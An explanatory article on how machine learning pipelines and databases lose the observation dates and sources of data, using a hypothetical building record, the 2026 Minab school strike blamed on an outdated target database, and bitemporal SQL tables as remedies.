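# Carrying the dates and sources of data through machine learning pipelines to decisions

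## The dates and sources of a data item, and how a pipeline loses them

A machine learning pipeline is a series of computing steps that turns raw data into a prediction or recommendation, using rules a program has learned from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Every item of data that enters the pipeline has a source and several dates, including the day someone observed what it describes and the day the record reached the database. The person who acts on the output often sees neither the source nor the dates. That is sometimes harmless, but people can die if the world has changed since the observation. This may have happened at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Reuters (2026) reported that outdated targeting data may explain an American strike there.

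### The stages of a pipeline

*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) gives a small example of a pipeline that uses New York taxi records to predict whether a rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. Each ride is one row with 17 attributes. One component cleans the rows, and another computes the model's inputs from them. A third trains the model on past rides, a fourth applies it to new ones, and a fifth collects the real tips afterwards, often late.

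Anyone who wants to follow the dates and sources of data has to track them from collection to decision. At *collection*, a person or an instrument observes something and a system records it. *Fusion* combines records from different sources about the same thing. The pipeline then computes *features*, which are values given to a model as input, such as a household's average monthly consumption. In *training*, a program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it, of which there can be billions) until its predictions fit past examples. The *output* is what the pipeline delivers for a new case, and the *decision* is what a person or system does in response.

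Ordinary software tends to break visibly, but machine learning pipelines also fail silently, and Shankar and Parameswaran list stale features among the silent faults. A model that receives last year's figure instead of this month's still returns a prediction in the usual format, with no error message.

### One building, three records

A hypothetical city service tells fire crews whether people live in a building. On 1 October 2026 a crew asks about one address, for which the service has an aerial image, an inspector's report and a meter reading.

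| Item | Observation time | Load time | What it indicates | Evidence age | Age by load time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial image | 10 June 2021 | 4 March 2023 | A warehouse | 1,939 days | 1,307 days |
| Inspection | 15 January 2024 | 20 January 2024 | A dwelling since 1 May 2022, 40 people | 990 days | 985 days |
| Meter reading | 1 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 10 people | 30 days | 29 days |

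The *observation time* is when someone or something saw or measured the thing described. A contributor to *SOSA time properties*, a mailing-list thread at W3C, the consortium that sets standards for the web, called the name "observationTime" "hopelessly ambiguous". It could mean the moment of the event or the moment the instrument delivered its result. The W3C wiki page *PhenomenonTime and resultTime* gives the example of a telescope whose output today concerns something that happened many years ago. For the aerial image, the observation time is when the camera took the picture, however long the processing took afterwards.

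The *valid time* of a fact is the period during which it was true in the world. The inspector visited in January 2024 but established that the building had been a dwelling since 1 May 2022, so the valid time of that fact starts about twenty months before the visit and has no known end.

The *load time* is when a record entered the database. It is the start of what database research calls the transaction time, a period that runs until someone deletes the record. Researchers have developed ways of storing the transaction time beside the valid time. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) describes the time when a fact is true as intrinsic to the fact, and the time when it happened to enter a database as "clearly an extrinsic property". Many databases also keep the date of the last change, which is even less closely tied to when the fact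 was true, because it is updated even when a clerk only corrects the spelling of a street name.

The remaining terms concern the use of the data. The *decision date* is the moment at which someone or something acts on an output, here 1 October 2026. An *evidence date* is the observation time of an input on which the output rests, and an output may have several; this one has three. Then:

evidence age = decision date − evidence date

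The *apparent age* is what a user gets by computing the age from whichever date survived, and it may be less than the evidence age. If only the load time of the image survived, its apparent age is 1,307 days, which is 632 too few. *DIRA* (2016), a framework for integrating data from several databases, has an equation that shows where the missing days went. It adds a value's age on arrival to the time since its arrival. The image was 632 days old when the city loaded it and has spent 1,307 days in the database since. Anyone who judges by load time has set the first term to zero. (*DIRA* itself goes on to set the second term to zero, on the assumption that users receive data as soon as the system obtains it. Here that would be the worse mistake.)

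Confusing load time with observation time can also create a false conflict between sources. Dated by its load time, the picture seems to show a warehouse in March 2023, ten months after people moved in according to the inspector. A careful official might start to doubt the inspector. The two sources are consistent when the picture is dated by its observation time, because the building was a warehouse in June 2021 and became a dwelling in May 2022.

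*Provenance* is the record of where a data item came from and who or what produced it. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) adds that this record is used to judge whether the item is reliable. *Lineage* is the part of provenance that links an item to its inputs and to the steps that produced it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), lineage covers "what happened to this data?", and provenance also covers who created it, under what authority and with what rights attached. In their worked example, a pipeline fills six blanks in a table of heart-disease records with substitute values, which have no observation time because nobody observed them. The lineage graph shows that the clean table was made from the raw one through this filling step. Without the graph, a later user would mistake the six values for measurements.

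### Old data is not always wrong

Age alone does not make data wrong. A five-year-old survey of a rocky coastline is still good enough for most maps, but yesterday morning's count of free hospital beds may already mislead an ambulance dispatcher. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026), which works from the ISO standards, defines currentness as "the degree to which data is of the right age". *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) likewise assesses whether the data's age suits the task. The same figure can be recent enough for one task and too old for another. *Report on Data Quality in Biobanks* (2018) notes that how recently a patient was weighed is critical when a doctor prescribes drugs. It would hardly matter for a study of average weights over a decade.

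*A Survey of Data Quality Measurement and Monitoring Tools* (2019) uses the word volatility for the speed at which data becomes irrelevant. One can put a number on it. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI, includes a formula by Heinrich and colleagues for the likelihood that a stored value is still valid:

Q = exp(−decline × age)

Each attribute has its own decline rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is 0.5 a day for a bed count and 0.00001 a day for a coastline. The bed count then has a 37% chance of still being right after two days, while the coastline has a 98% chance after 1,939 days.

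The formula's accuracy depends on the rate, which somebody has to choose. It also assumes that the rate stays constant, which suits a large stock of buildings better than one street where developers are converting warehouses one after another. Even facts about a single building age at different speeds. The outline of the roof in the 2021 image is probably still correct, the use of the building was already out of date when the city loaded the picture, and the 40 people the inspector recorded may have moved out within months. The formula also requires the age of each data point, so *Metric Hub* recommends that each one carry metadata indicating its age. The formula overstates confidence when the apparent age is too low.

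### Five ways to lose a date

**The load time overwrites the observation time.** The 2021 photograph is dated March 2023 in the city's table because that is when it was loaded. This happens easily because the database adds the load time automatically, while somebody has to deliberately copy the observation time.

Field names make it even easier to confuse these dates. Planet (2023), a company that sells satellite images, announced a field called "created" for the date on which it first published the imagery. In PySTAC, a software library for catalogues of such data, "created" refers to when the metadata was created for one kind of object and when the data was created for another. None of these dates is when the satellite passed overhead. MAAP, a NASA and European Space Agency platform for sharing satellite data, keeps the dates in separate fields. In its example, a map of forest biomass covers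 the year 2020 and has a creation date of January 2024, while the address of the map file contains what appears to be a third date, 25 November 2024. A user who took the creation date for the date of the evidence would be wrong by at least three years.

*Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026), a study of surveillance and command systems that act on data from several sensors, measures the age of information from the moment a sensor generates the observation. When a newer observation arrives, the age falls to the delay that observation has already undergone, never to zero. The latest arrival is not always the freshest information, since a delayed message may contain an older observation than one already received.

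**A summary or average loses the date.** If the service averages the inspector's 40 people and the meter's 10, it gets 25, a number that nobody observed on any date. Averaging the dates as well does not help. The mean of the three evidence ages is 986 days, which happens to be close to the inspection's 990 and hides both the five-year-old picture and the month-old reading. A date range is less misleading, and MAAP's guidance allows a start and an end date. However, a user of the biomass map still cannot tell whether the value for a given patch of forest reflects conditions in March or in September.

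**A join can drop the date.** A join matches rows from two tables by something they share, such as an address, and copies chosen columns into a new table. The engineer who prepares the model's inputs copies the number of residents but not the inspection date, so "40 people" has no date in the new table. The new table may well have its own date, from last night's rebuild, which makes even the 2021 photograph appear to be one day old.

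Logs may not restore this information. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) reports that they typically record provenance only for whole files. Such a log would show that the new table drew on the city's inspections file, which covers years of visits, but not that this row came from the visit of 15 January 2024. The paper's method would show this because it records provenance for each data record.

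**Training spreads it across model weights.** The city's model may have learned from thousands of older cases that a warehouse with low consumption is empty, but no weight records the year in which that was true. Each training example shifts many weights a little, and later examples shift the same weights again, so a date has no single place in the model. The English High Court described weights similarly in a copyright case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*. As Darapaneni and colleagues recount, the court held in November 2025 that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion are not "infringing copies" of the training images, because the model neither stores nor reproduces them. The ruling concerns one model and may still be appealed, but its description seems right for weights in general.

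A date for the model as a whole can survive training. For a language model this is the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. It is a weak substitute for the dates of individual items, because it roughly limits how new the evidence can be but not how old. The records about the building in question, by contrast, reach the model as features when the crew queries it, and their dates can be passed along with them if someone has built a way to do so.

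**An interface leaves it out.** The database holds all three observation times, but the crew's tablet shows only "Occupied: yes". There may be a decent reason for this, since people read the screen in a moving vehicle. Of the five losses, this is the easiest to repair, because the dates are still in the database. A dropped column is also recoverable if the new table keeps an identifier that leads back to the original row. But unless the city kept the inputs, no one can tell from the average of 25, or from a set of weights, which data went into it or when anyone observed them.

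### How sources disappear

Pipelines lose sources at the same five points. When the city loads a record, it can replace the observer's name with that of the delivering system, so that the inspector's report becomes an item from "the data warehouse". The average of 25 people cannot be attributed to either the inspector or the meter. This loss matters because the inspector counted people, while the meter recorded consumption, from which someone inferred the number of people. The inferred number is still not a count, even if it is more recent.

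A join that drops the source column can make one report look like two independent ones, which is worse than leaving the source blank. Suppose the housing department copied the inspector's figure of 40 people into its own register, and the service later joins that register to its table. The table then has two matching figures, and only their lineage shows that both came from one visit.

The source of training data is often lost before training starts. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the origins of the huge text and image collections behind today's general-purpose models as thinly documented in most cases. LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, consists of web addresses and captions with minimal information about rights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites similar findings by the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented problems with licensing and attribution across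 widely used collections. Training occasionally leaves a trace of a source, but not a useful one. In the Getty case, the court found limited trade-mark infringement where Stable Diffusion's outputs reproduced Getty's watermark. Such a watermark is worse than no source because it credits Getty with a picture it never took.

The crew sees "Occupied: yes" on the interface and cannot tell whether it came from an inspector's visit or a guess based on a meter. For pictures, content credentials are a partial technical remedy. These are optional signed statements about a file's origin and edits, stored inside the file. Darapaneni and colleagues note that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip them. If a firefighter sends a colleague a screenshot of the aerial image, the screenshot will not carry the original's credentials. Genuine pictures lose their credentials this way, so a missing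 credential is not a sign that a picture is false.

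## The Minab school strike and the old data behind it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. It had been a school for about ten years, but American target data still listed it as part of the base.

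Unusually many dates are public for a failure of this kind, but most come from unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026) is a Russian translation of a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an article in the Los Angeles Times. The two pieces share so many details that they almost certainly go back to the same reporting, so their agreement does not confirm those details, just as the housing department's copied figure did not confirm the inspector's.

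The number of dead is also uncertain, and the main figures all come from Iranian officials or state media. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Of those pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports describe a girls' school. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Reuters reported that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva gave a figure of 150 students. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), whose staff matched some of the reported names with details on body bags and caskets. As of July, nobody had established a complete list of the dead,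 according to a reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### From naval base to school to target

PolitiFact reports that satellite images show the building as part of the naval base in 2013 and separated from it by a partition by 2016. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* says that between those dates a fence went up and the watchtowers came down. The site also gained three public entrances, a sports field on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. After the strike, Gizmodo reported, Washington Post reporter Evan Hill pointed out that the school's colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth at least eight years earlier, in 2018 or before.

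In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets noticed that the supposed naval facility had become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets. InoSMI and The Decoder report that the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the site repeatedly over the following years but did not change the database.

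The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the article, officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is running the war against Iran, created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The newspaper also reported that the targeting staff had used images that had not been updated for seven years.

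| Item | Date | Age on 28 February 2026 | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the target database | Out of date by 2016 | At least 9 years | Part of a naval base |
| Imagery used for targeting | About 2019 | About 7 years | Presumably a fenced-off building with murals |
| Analyst's note | 2019 | 6 to 7 years | A school |

The usual explanation, that the Americans looked at an old picture, does not fit the dates. If the imagery dated from about 2019, the fence had already stood for at least two years, and the murals were there too. An analyst who looked at the site that same year did see a school. The staff who prepared the strike were more likely misled by the label, which was older than the picture, or did not look at the picture closely. A screen that showed only the imagery date would have made the information about the target seem seven years old, when the label was at least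 nine years old.

A clinic at the site is a better example of how an image can be too old. According to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported*, the clinic was walled off from the base between 2022 and 2023, so an image from 2019 could not have shown the separation.

### The database and its late successor

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it.

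Its records have been badly out of date before. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria was 10 to 20 years old. Some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened sharply in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there with new satellite pictures and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

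These episodes suggest that records go out of date where nobody expects a war, and that a government discovers this when it wants to fight one there. Iran is a poor example of such neglect, because American officials had been developing potential targets there for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and somebody repeatedly reviewed the Minab site. More attention to Iran in general would not necessarily have corrected this record.

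The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which uses machine learning and needs less manual entry. The Decoder reports that the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system. A DIA spokesperson who was asked about the flaws and the delay did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

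The public evidence does not show that MARS would have saved the school. At least two databases in which analysts record what they see in imagery have never been connected to MIDB. For the 2019 note to reach MIDB, it needed such a connection or someone to copy one line from one system to the other. Neither requires machine learning, and the note would also have been absent from a more modern database if nobody had connected that database to the one holding the note. The Pentagon seems to recognise the problem. An unpublished targeting document, revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg, calls for standardised target intelligence across the whole system and warns against relying on local databases, but acknowledges that no single solution has emerged.

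### Three failures with different remedies

Most headlines blamed outdated intelligence. That covers only one of three failures, and curing it alone might not have been enough.

The label rested on old evidence. Lewis, an analyst whom NPR interviewed, pointed out that teams have to track and update thousands of targets across Iran. Some records will always be out of date, so it matters whether someone rechecks the dangerous ones before acting on them.

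In this case an analyst had rechecked the building, but the correction never reached the target record. Better satellite pictures would not have solved this, because if another analyst had spotted the school in 2025 and noted it in the same tool, CENTCOM would still have had the wrong label in 2026. The remedy is to link the systems so that a note about a building appears beside every target record for it. The later reviews may have made matters worse. If each one gave the record a new review date, the entry would have looked recently confirmed. Whether MIDB works this way is not public.

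Finally, none of the required checks stopped the old record from being used. According to Just Security, American doctrine requires officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources before they accept a target, so they may not simply copy a label from a database. A military lawyer also has to confirm that each target is lawful. But a lawyer who receives only the DIA's label, which identifies the site as a naval base, will conclude that the target is lawful, and this approval adds no evidence that the label is correct.

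Another step, target vetting, is optional and tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this vetting. One former senior intelligence official said it was unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

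Human reviewers would have checked the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor. If they noticed an anomaly, common practice was to send the target for further review by computer vision software, which can compare satellite images and find changes. The weakness of this order is that a reviewer who sees only one old image has nothing to compare it with and little reason to ask for the software's comparison.

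The military also keeps a list of places it must not strike, which could in principle have caught the error independently of the target database. TribLive reported that, according to a person who had worked at the Pentagon, it was well known there that the list was out of date. The same person said work on updating it had stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the responsible office. A CENTCOM spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person on this task, but gave no further details.

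One check did concern the age of the evidence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders received database warnings about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets and approved the strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and repeatedly prompted staff to verify the old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

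If CNN's sources are right, information about the age of the evidence reached the people who approved the strikes and they went ahead anyway, which suggests that carrying dates through a pipeline is not enough. The warnings may have been too general. Common Dreams, which also relayed CNN's report, describes messages about the intelligence behind the target list as a whole, and a commander who learns that a list is old still cannot tell which entry on it is now a school. Commanders could also bypass the warnings. Blocking each target until someone had looked at a recent image would have taken time, which is presumably why nobody wanted it in the first hours of a war, but a building that had stood in the same place for years could have been checked well before the war began.

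### The part AI played

The Maven Smart System is software from Palantir that the US military uses to plan and direct operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. By March 2026 every regional command was using the system, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult "eight or nine systems".

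Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Anthropic's language model Claude works inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. Newswav describes a smaller role, in which Claude identifies points of interest for military intelligence but does not explicitly create targets. Under either account, one cannot conclude from the number that the school was among the suggestions.

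Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame human analysts for missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database, and officials for overlooking changes in the satellite imagery. The base was probably a deliberate target, meaning that staff had selected it in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. The sources say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

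The first part of this argument is strong. If the label dates from before 2016, it is older than Project Maven, so Maven cannot have created it. The United States has also made this kind of mistake without such software. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly relying on an outdated map, as Just Security notes. In Minab the outdated source was a database entry that staff had reviewed repeatedly, but both cases involved a fixed building and information that was no longer true.

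The claim that AI would have avoided the error is weaker. A program can find a school on the internet only if someone has set it to look, and it needs to be given two images before it can compare them. By Albergotti's own account, the comparison software was used after a human had noticed something odd.

A system can also pass on a false label that it did not create. Just Security suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in the DIA's old target codes without verifying them, it may have given them a false appearance of analytical confidence. This is a plausible danger for any system that merges many sources into one display, because an entry from the 1980s database can look much like this morning's drone picture unless the display shows the date of each. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels that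 Maven's AI generates. But the Minab label came from the DIA, so a rule about AI-generated labels might not have covered it.

The strongest evidence that AI mattered came seven months after Albergotti's article, when Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the Pentagon's own inquiry blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Crust News, the small partisan outlet that relays this, does not explain what the staff relied on AI for. They may have trusted it to choose sites, or assumed that it would catch out-of-date entries. The second would fit well with what Albergotti's sources say, because people could have made the original error and then expected software to find it.

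In a BBC report summarised under the title *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, a Palantir representative named Mosley said that the company's military customers decide who gets to make which decision. Palantir does not run MIDB, but a company that merges other people's records into one display still chooses whether the display shows how old each record is.

Some targeting experts now want more automation. One proposal is to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would probably have worked for Minab, since the school had been easy to find for years. The Pentagon has since announced a similar initiative for AI agents. None of these measures corrects the official database by itself. If Maven flags a school and, as with the 2019 note, nobody changes the MIDB entry, the next person who uses MIDB will get the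 naval base again.

### What the public record leaves open

It is still unclear whether the people who approved the strike saw the date of the imagery. CNN's sources describe warnings about potential targets in Iran, but not a date shown beside the image of this building. The difference could matter legally. Based on the preliminary findings, Just Security thinks commanders are unlikely to be criminally liable under international law without evidence that someone specifically warned them that the building was wrongly classified. A warning that the data is old is less specific than a warning that the target is a school. Dereliction of duty under American military law has a lower threshold, and Just Security thinks it could apply if investigators can trace the failure to update the record to a particular person.

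Some basic facts about the attack are unsettled. Crust News reports two missiles and Just Security three, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's reconstruction treats the number as unknown. In March, investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the wrong information had passed between the agencies, according to the New York Times report that Gizmodo cites. They were also looking at the agency that examines satellite images for the military.

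A fuller review of the intelligence might have answered some of this. After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally go through all the relevant satellite imagery and other sources. CNN's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this review, and that CENTCOM had restricted the interviews from the separate inquiry to a handful of officers. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace the usual review and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have.

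The general leading the inquiry, who came from outside CENTCOM, submitted an initial report in April. CENTCOM then held on to it. The official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces was possible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged that the failure to update the targeting database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

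Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Pentagon's report would be withheld until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported the same. The Pentagon's report does not appear to have been released as of early December.

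## Storing more than one date for each fact

Anyone who investigates the Minab strike needs to know what the target database contained about the building on 28 February 2026, even if somebody has corrected the entry since. In an ordinary table, a correction replaces the old value. In a *bitemporal table*, each row has a start and an end for both the valid time and the transaction time, and a correction or deletion ends the row's transaction time but leaves the row in place.

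The city's building from the first section works as an example. On 4 March 2023 the city loads the aerial image and enters one row:

| Use | Valid from | Valid to | Loaded | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 10 June 2021 | Until further notice | 4 March 2023 | – |

On 1 July 2023 an official asks what the building was on 1 June 2022. The row covers that day, so the answer is a warehouse. This is wrong, since people had moved in a month before that day, but nobody at the city knew. On 20 January 2024 the city loads the inspector's report, and one row becomes three:

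| Use | Valid from | Valid to | Loaded | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 10 June 2021 | Until further notice | 4 March 2023 | 20 January 2024 |
| Warehouse | 10 June 2021 | 1 May 2022 | 20 January 2024 | – |
| Dwelling | 1 May 2022 | Until further notice | 20 January 2024 | – |

When the official asks the same question on 1 February 2024, the answer is a dwelling. The official can still get the July answer by restricting the query to rows that were current on 1 July 2023, which leaves the first row.

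An ordinary update would have changed "warehouse" to "dwelling" in the only row and erased the July answer. Storing only valid time would also have lost it. The table would then contain just the last two rows, which are a correct history of the building but don't show that the city ever believed anything else. If a fire crew had gone to the building in July 2023 and not searched it for residents, an investigator with only those two rows would conclude that the crew had ignored a record of a dwelling. The makers of XTDB, a database that keeps both periods in every table, describe a similar case in which an auditor asks someone to justify an old decision, but the value known today is different from the one that person used.

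### From Snodgrass to SQL:2011

In 1985 Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn set out the distinction between the two times. In 1992 Snodgrass proposed adding both to SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a committee finished a design called TSQL2 two years later. The database theorists Chris Date and Hugh Darwen criticised it heavily, and the standards body ISO abandoned that part of the standard in 2001. A different, more modest design became part of the standard in December 2011, in the SQL:2011 edition.

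Writers have never agreed on names for the two kinds of time, and PGCon's *Temporal Databases* (2019), a set of conference slides, lists five pairs. SQL:2011 calls valid time "application time" and transaction time "system time". Two of the other names are easy to confuse, because Date, Darwen and Lorentzos use "stated time" for valid time, while Johnston's "assertion time" corresponds to transaction time.

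In SQL:2011 the city's table looks like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE building_use (
  building_id INTEGER NOT NULL,
  use_type    VARCHAR(20) NOT NULL,
  valid_from  DATE NOT NULL,
  valid_to    DATE NOT NULL,
  load_from   TIMESTAMP(6) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW START,
  load_to     TIMESTAMP(6) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW END,
  PERIOD FOR valid_period (valid_from, valid_to),
  PERIOD FOR SYSTEM_TIME (load_from, load_to),
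  PRIMARY KEY (building_id, valid_period WITHOUT OVERLAPS)
) WITH SYSTEM VERSIONING;
```

The first `PERIOD` line creates the application-time period, whose dates the user supplies. The second creates the system-time period, which the database fills in and users cannot edit. `WITH SYSTEM VERSIONING` makes the database keep superseded rows. The primary key prevents two current rows from giving the same building two uses on the same day. Both periods include their start and exclude their end, so on 1 May 2022 the building counts only as a dwelling.

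The inspector's correction is a single command:

```sql
UPDATE building_use
  FOR PORTION OF valid_period
  FROM DATE '2022-05-01' TO DATE '9999-12-31'
  SET use_type = 'dwelling'
  WHERE building_id = 17;
```

The database splits the warehouse row at 1 May 2022, changes the later part and archives the original. This query then reproduces the answer of July 2023:

```sql
SELECT use_type
FROM building_use
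  FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2023-07-01 12:00:00'
WHERE building_id = 17
  AND valid_period CONTAINS DATE '2022-06-01';
```

It returns "warehouse". With 1 February 2024 as the system time, it returns "dwelling".

Database products only partly follow the SQL:2011 standard for temporal data. Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019) found that every major database it covered had some temporal support, but none had complete support.

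### The observation time is still missing

The date of the inspector's visit, 15 January 2024, is not in the table. The load time differs from it by only five days, but for the aerial image the gap was 632 days.

The photograph's date appears in the table as the start of the warehouse period only because the city had no better start date. If a clerk had found a building permit from 1998, the table would show the warehouse as valid from 1998 and would not include the photograph's date.

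The second row is the most misleading of the three because someone who sorts the table by load time will mistake it for new evidence. Its load time is recent because the database created the row on 20 January 2024, when it split the original. But the evidence that the building was a warehouse is still the 2021 photograph, and only the end date comes from the inspector.

A bitemporal table therefore needs at least one more column, for the observation time. A separate table of observations is better, because one row can rest on several of them, as this one does. Each observation then has its own date and source, and each fact links to the observations behind it. ("Describing dates and sources in a standard form" covers how to pass these on to other systems.)

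### The problem of "now"

The dwelling row is valid "until further notice". Nobody has inspected the building since January 2024, yet a query on 1 October 2026 still returns "dwelling", and so will a query in 2050 if nobody changes the row. The label on the Minab school had the same defect, since an uncorrected record still looks current.

SQL queries can use the current date, but a column cannot store a moving "now". Programmers usually enter a date in the distant future instead, such as the 31 December 9999 in the command above. *On the Semantics of “Now” in Databases* (Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues, 1997) explains the problem with the example of Jane, who becomes an assistant professor on 1 June. If her row ends at "forever", the database records that she will hold the post for about 8,000 years. When she leaves, the real end date contradicts the old one, though it should only make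 it more precise.

Several researchers had proposed letting the database store "now" as a variable, but this errs in the other direction. On 9 July, a query about who will be employed on 10 July leaves Jane out, because her row ends on the current date. The answer to a query can also change even if the data doesn't. If asked whether Jane is employed on 11 July, the database returns no on 10 July and yes on 12 July.

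Storing "now" also requires that every change reach the database by the time it takes effect, which Clifford and colleagues call the punctuality assumption. Few organisations meet it. If a university records changes up to three days late, Jane's employment is certain only up to three days ago and merely possible since then.

Their solution is to give a date two bounds. Suppose a period starts somewhere between *a* and *b* and ends somewhere between *c* and *d*. Then:

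definite period = from *b* to *c*

possible period = from *a* to *d*

For Jane, *a* and *b* are both 1 June, *c* is "now minus three days" and *d* is 1 January 2028, when she must retire. The definite period grows by a day every day without any update. Before a query runs, the database replaces "now" with the date from which the user wants to view the data, so the programs that process queries need little change.

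This elegant treatment probably suits a payroll, where somebody will notice fairly soon that Jane has left, but it suits the city badly. The warehouse conversion took effect on 1 May 2022 and reached the table 629 days later, and nobody had promised to report it within three days or any other period. With "now minus three days" as the bound, the city would have been certain on 1 July 2023 that the building was still a warehouse on 28 June.

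### A last-confirmed date

To stop the lower bound from moving by itself, the city stores a *last-confirmed date*, the observation time of the latest evidence that the fact was still true. It changes this date only when someone or something observes the building again. The framework of Clifford and colleagues can represent this. In another version of the example, the university hires Jane for at least two months, so her end date lies between 31 July and forever, and neither bound moves. For the dwelling, the lower bound is 15 January 2024 and the upper bound is open.

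The answers are more useful when they include the date of last confirmation. On 1 July 2023 the official would have learned that the building was a warehouse when last confirmed on 10 June 2021, 356 days before the date the official was asking about. On 1 October 2026 the crew would learn that it was a dwelling when last confirmed 990 days earlier. Neither could tell from the database whether anything had changed since, but both could see that nobody had checked.

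Someone has to decide what counts as confirming a fact. The confirmation date should change only after an observation that could have revealed a change in the fact. A reviewer who just opens the record and approves it has made no such observation. If a lax rule lets that approval update the date, the date can mislead readers, which is worse than having no confirmation date.

A new observation may confirm some attributes of a building but not others. A new aerial image can confirm the outline of the roof, but might look the same whether the building houses people or stores goods. The meter reading of 1 September 2026 is consistent with either a dwelling or a small workshop. A cautious city would therefore need more than one date per row, so that it could keep 15 January 2024 as the last-confirmed date for the building's use and store the reading as a separate, indirect estimate of the number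 of residents.

### What current databases support

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, partly supports valid time. Version 18 added keys that forbid overlapping periods and foreign keys that cover a period. The non-overlapping keys stop a clerk from entering the building as both a warehouse and a dwelling for the same month. They also stop the city from storing two sources that disagree, unless the source is part of the key.

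A foreign key is a rule that a row may refer only to something that exists in another table. The temporal version requires what the row refers to to exist for the whole period the row covers. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Temporal Tables*, a shop offers one variant of a product from 2020 to 2026, so the product must exist throughout those years. Several product rows may together cover that period, for instance because the price changed. The city could use the same rule to reject a count of residents for months in which it has no record of the building.

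PostgreSQL does not keep load-time history by itself. To record it, users can write triggers, which are small programs that run whenever a row changes, or install an add-on. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Temporal Extensions* describes an add-on that moves each old row to a history table, but for years the add-on's developers have released only compatibility patches. A rewrite for cloud services that do not allow such add-ons was at an early stage.

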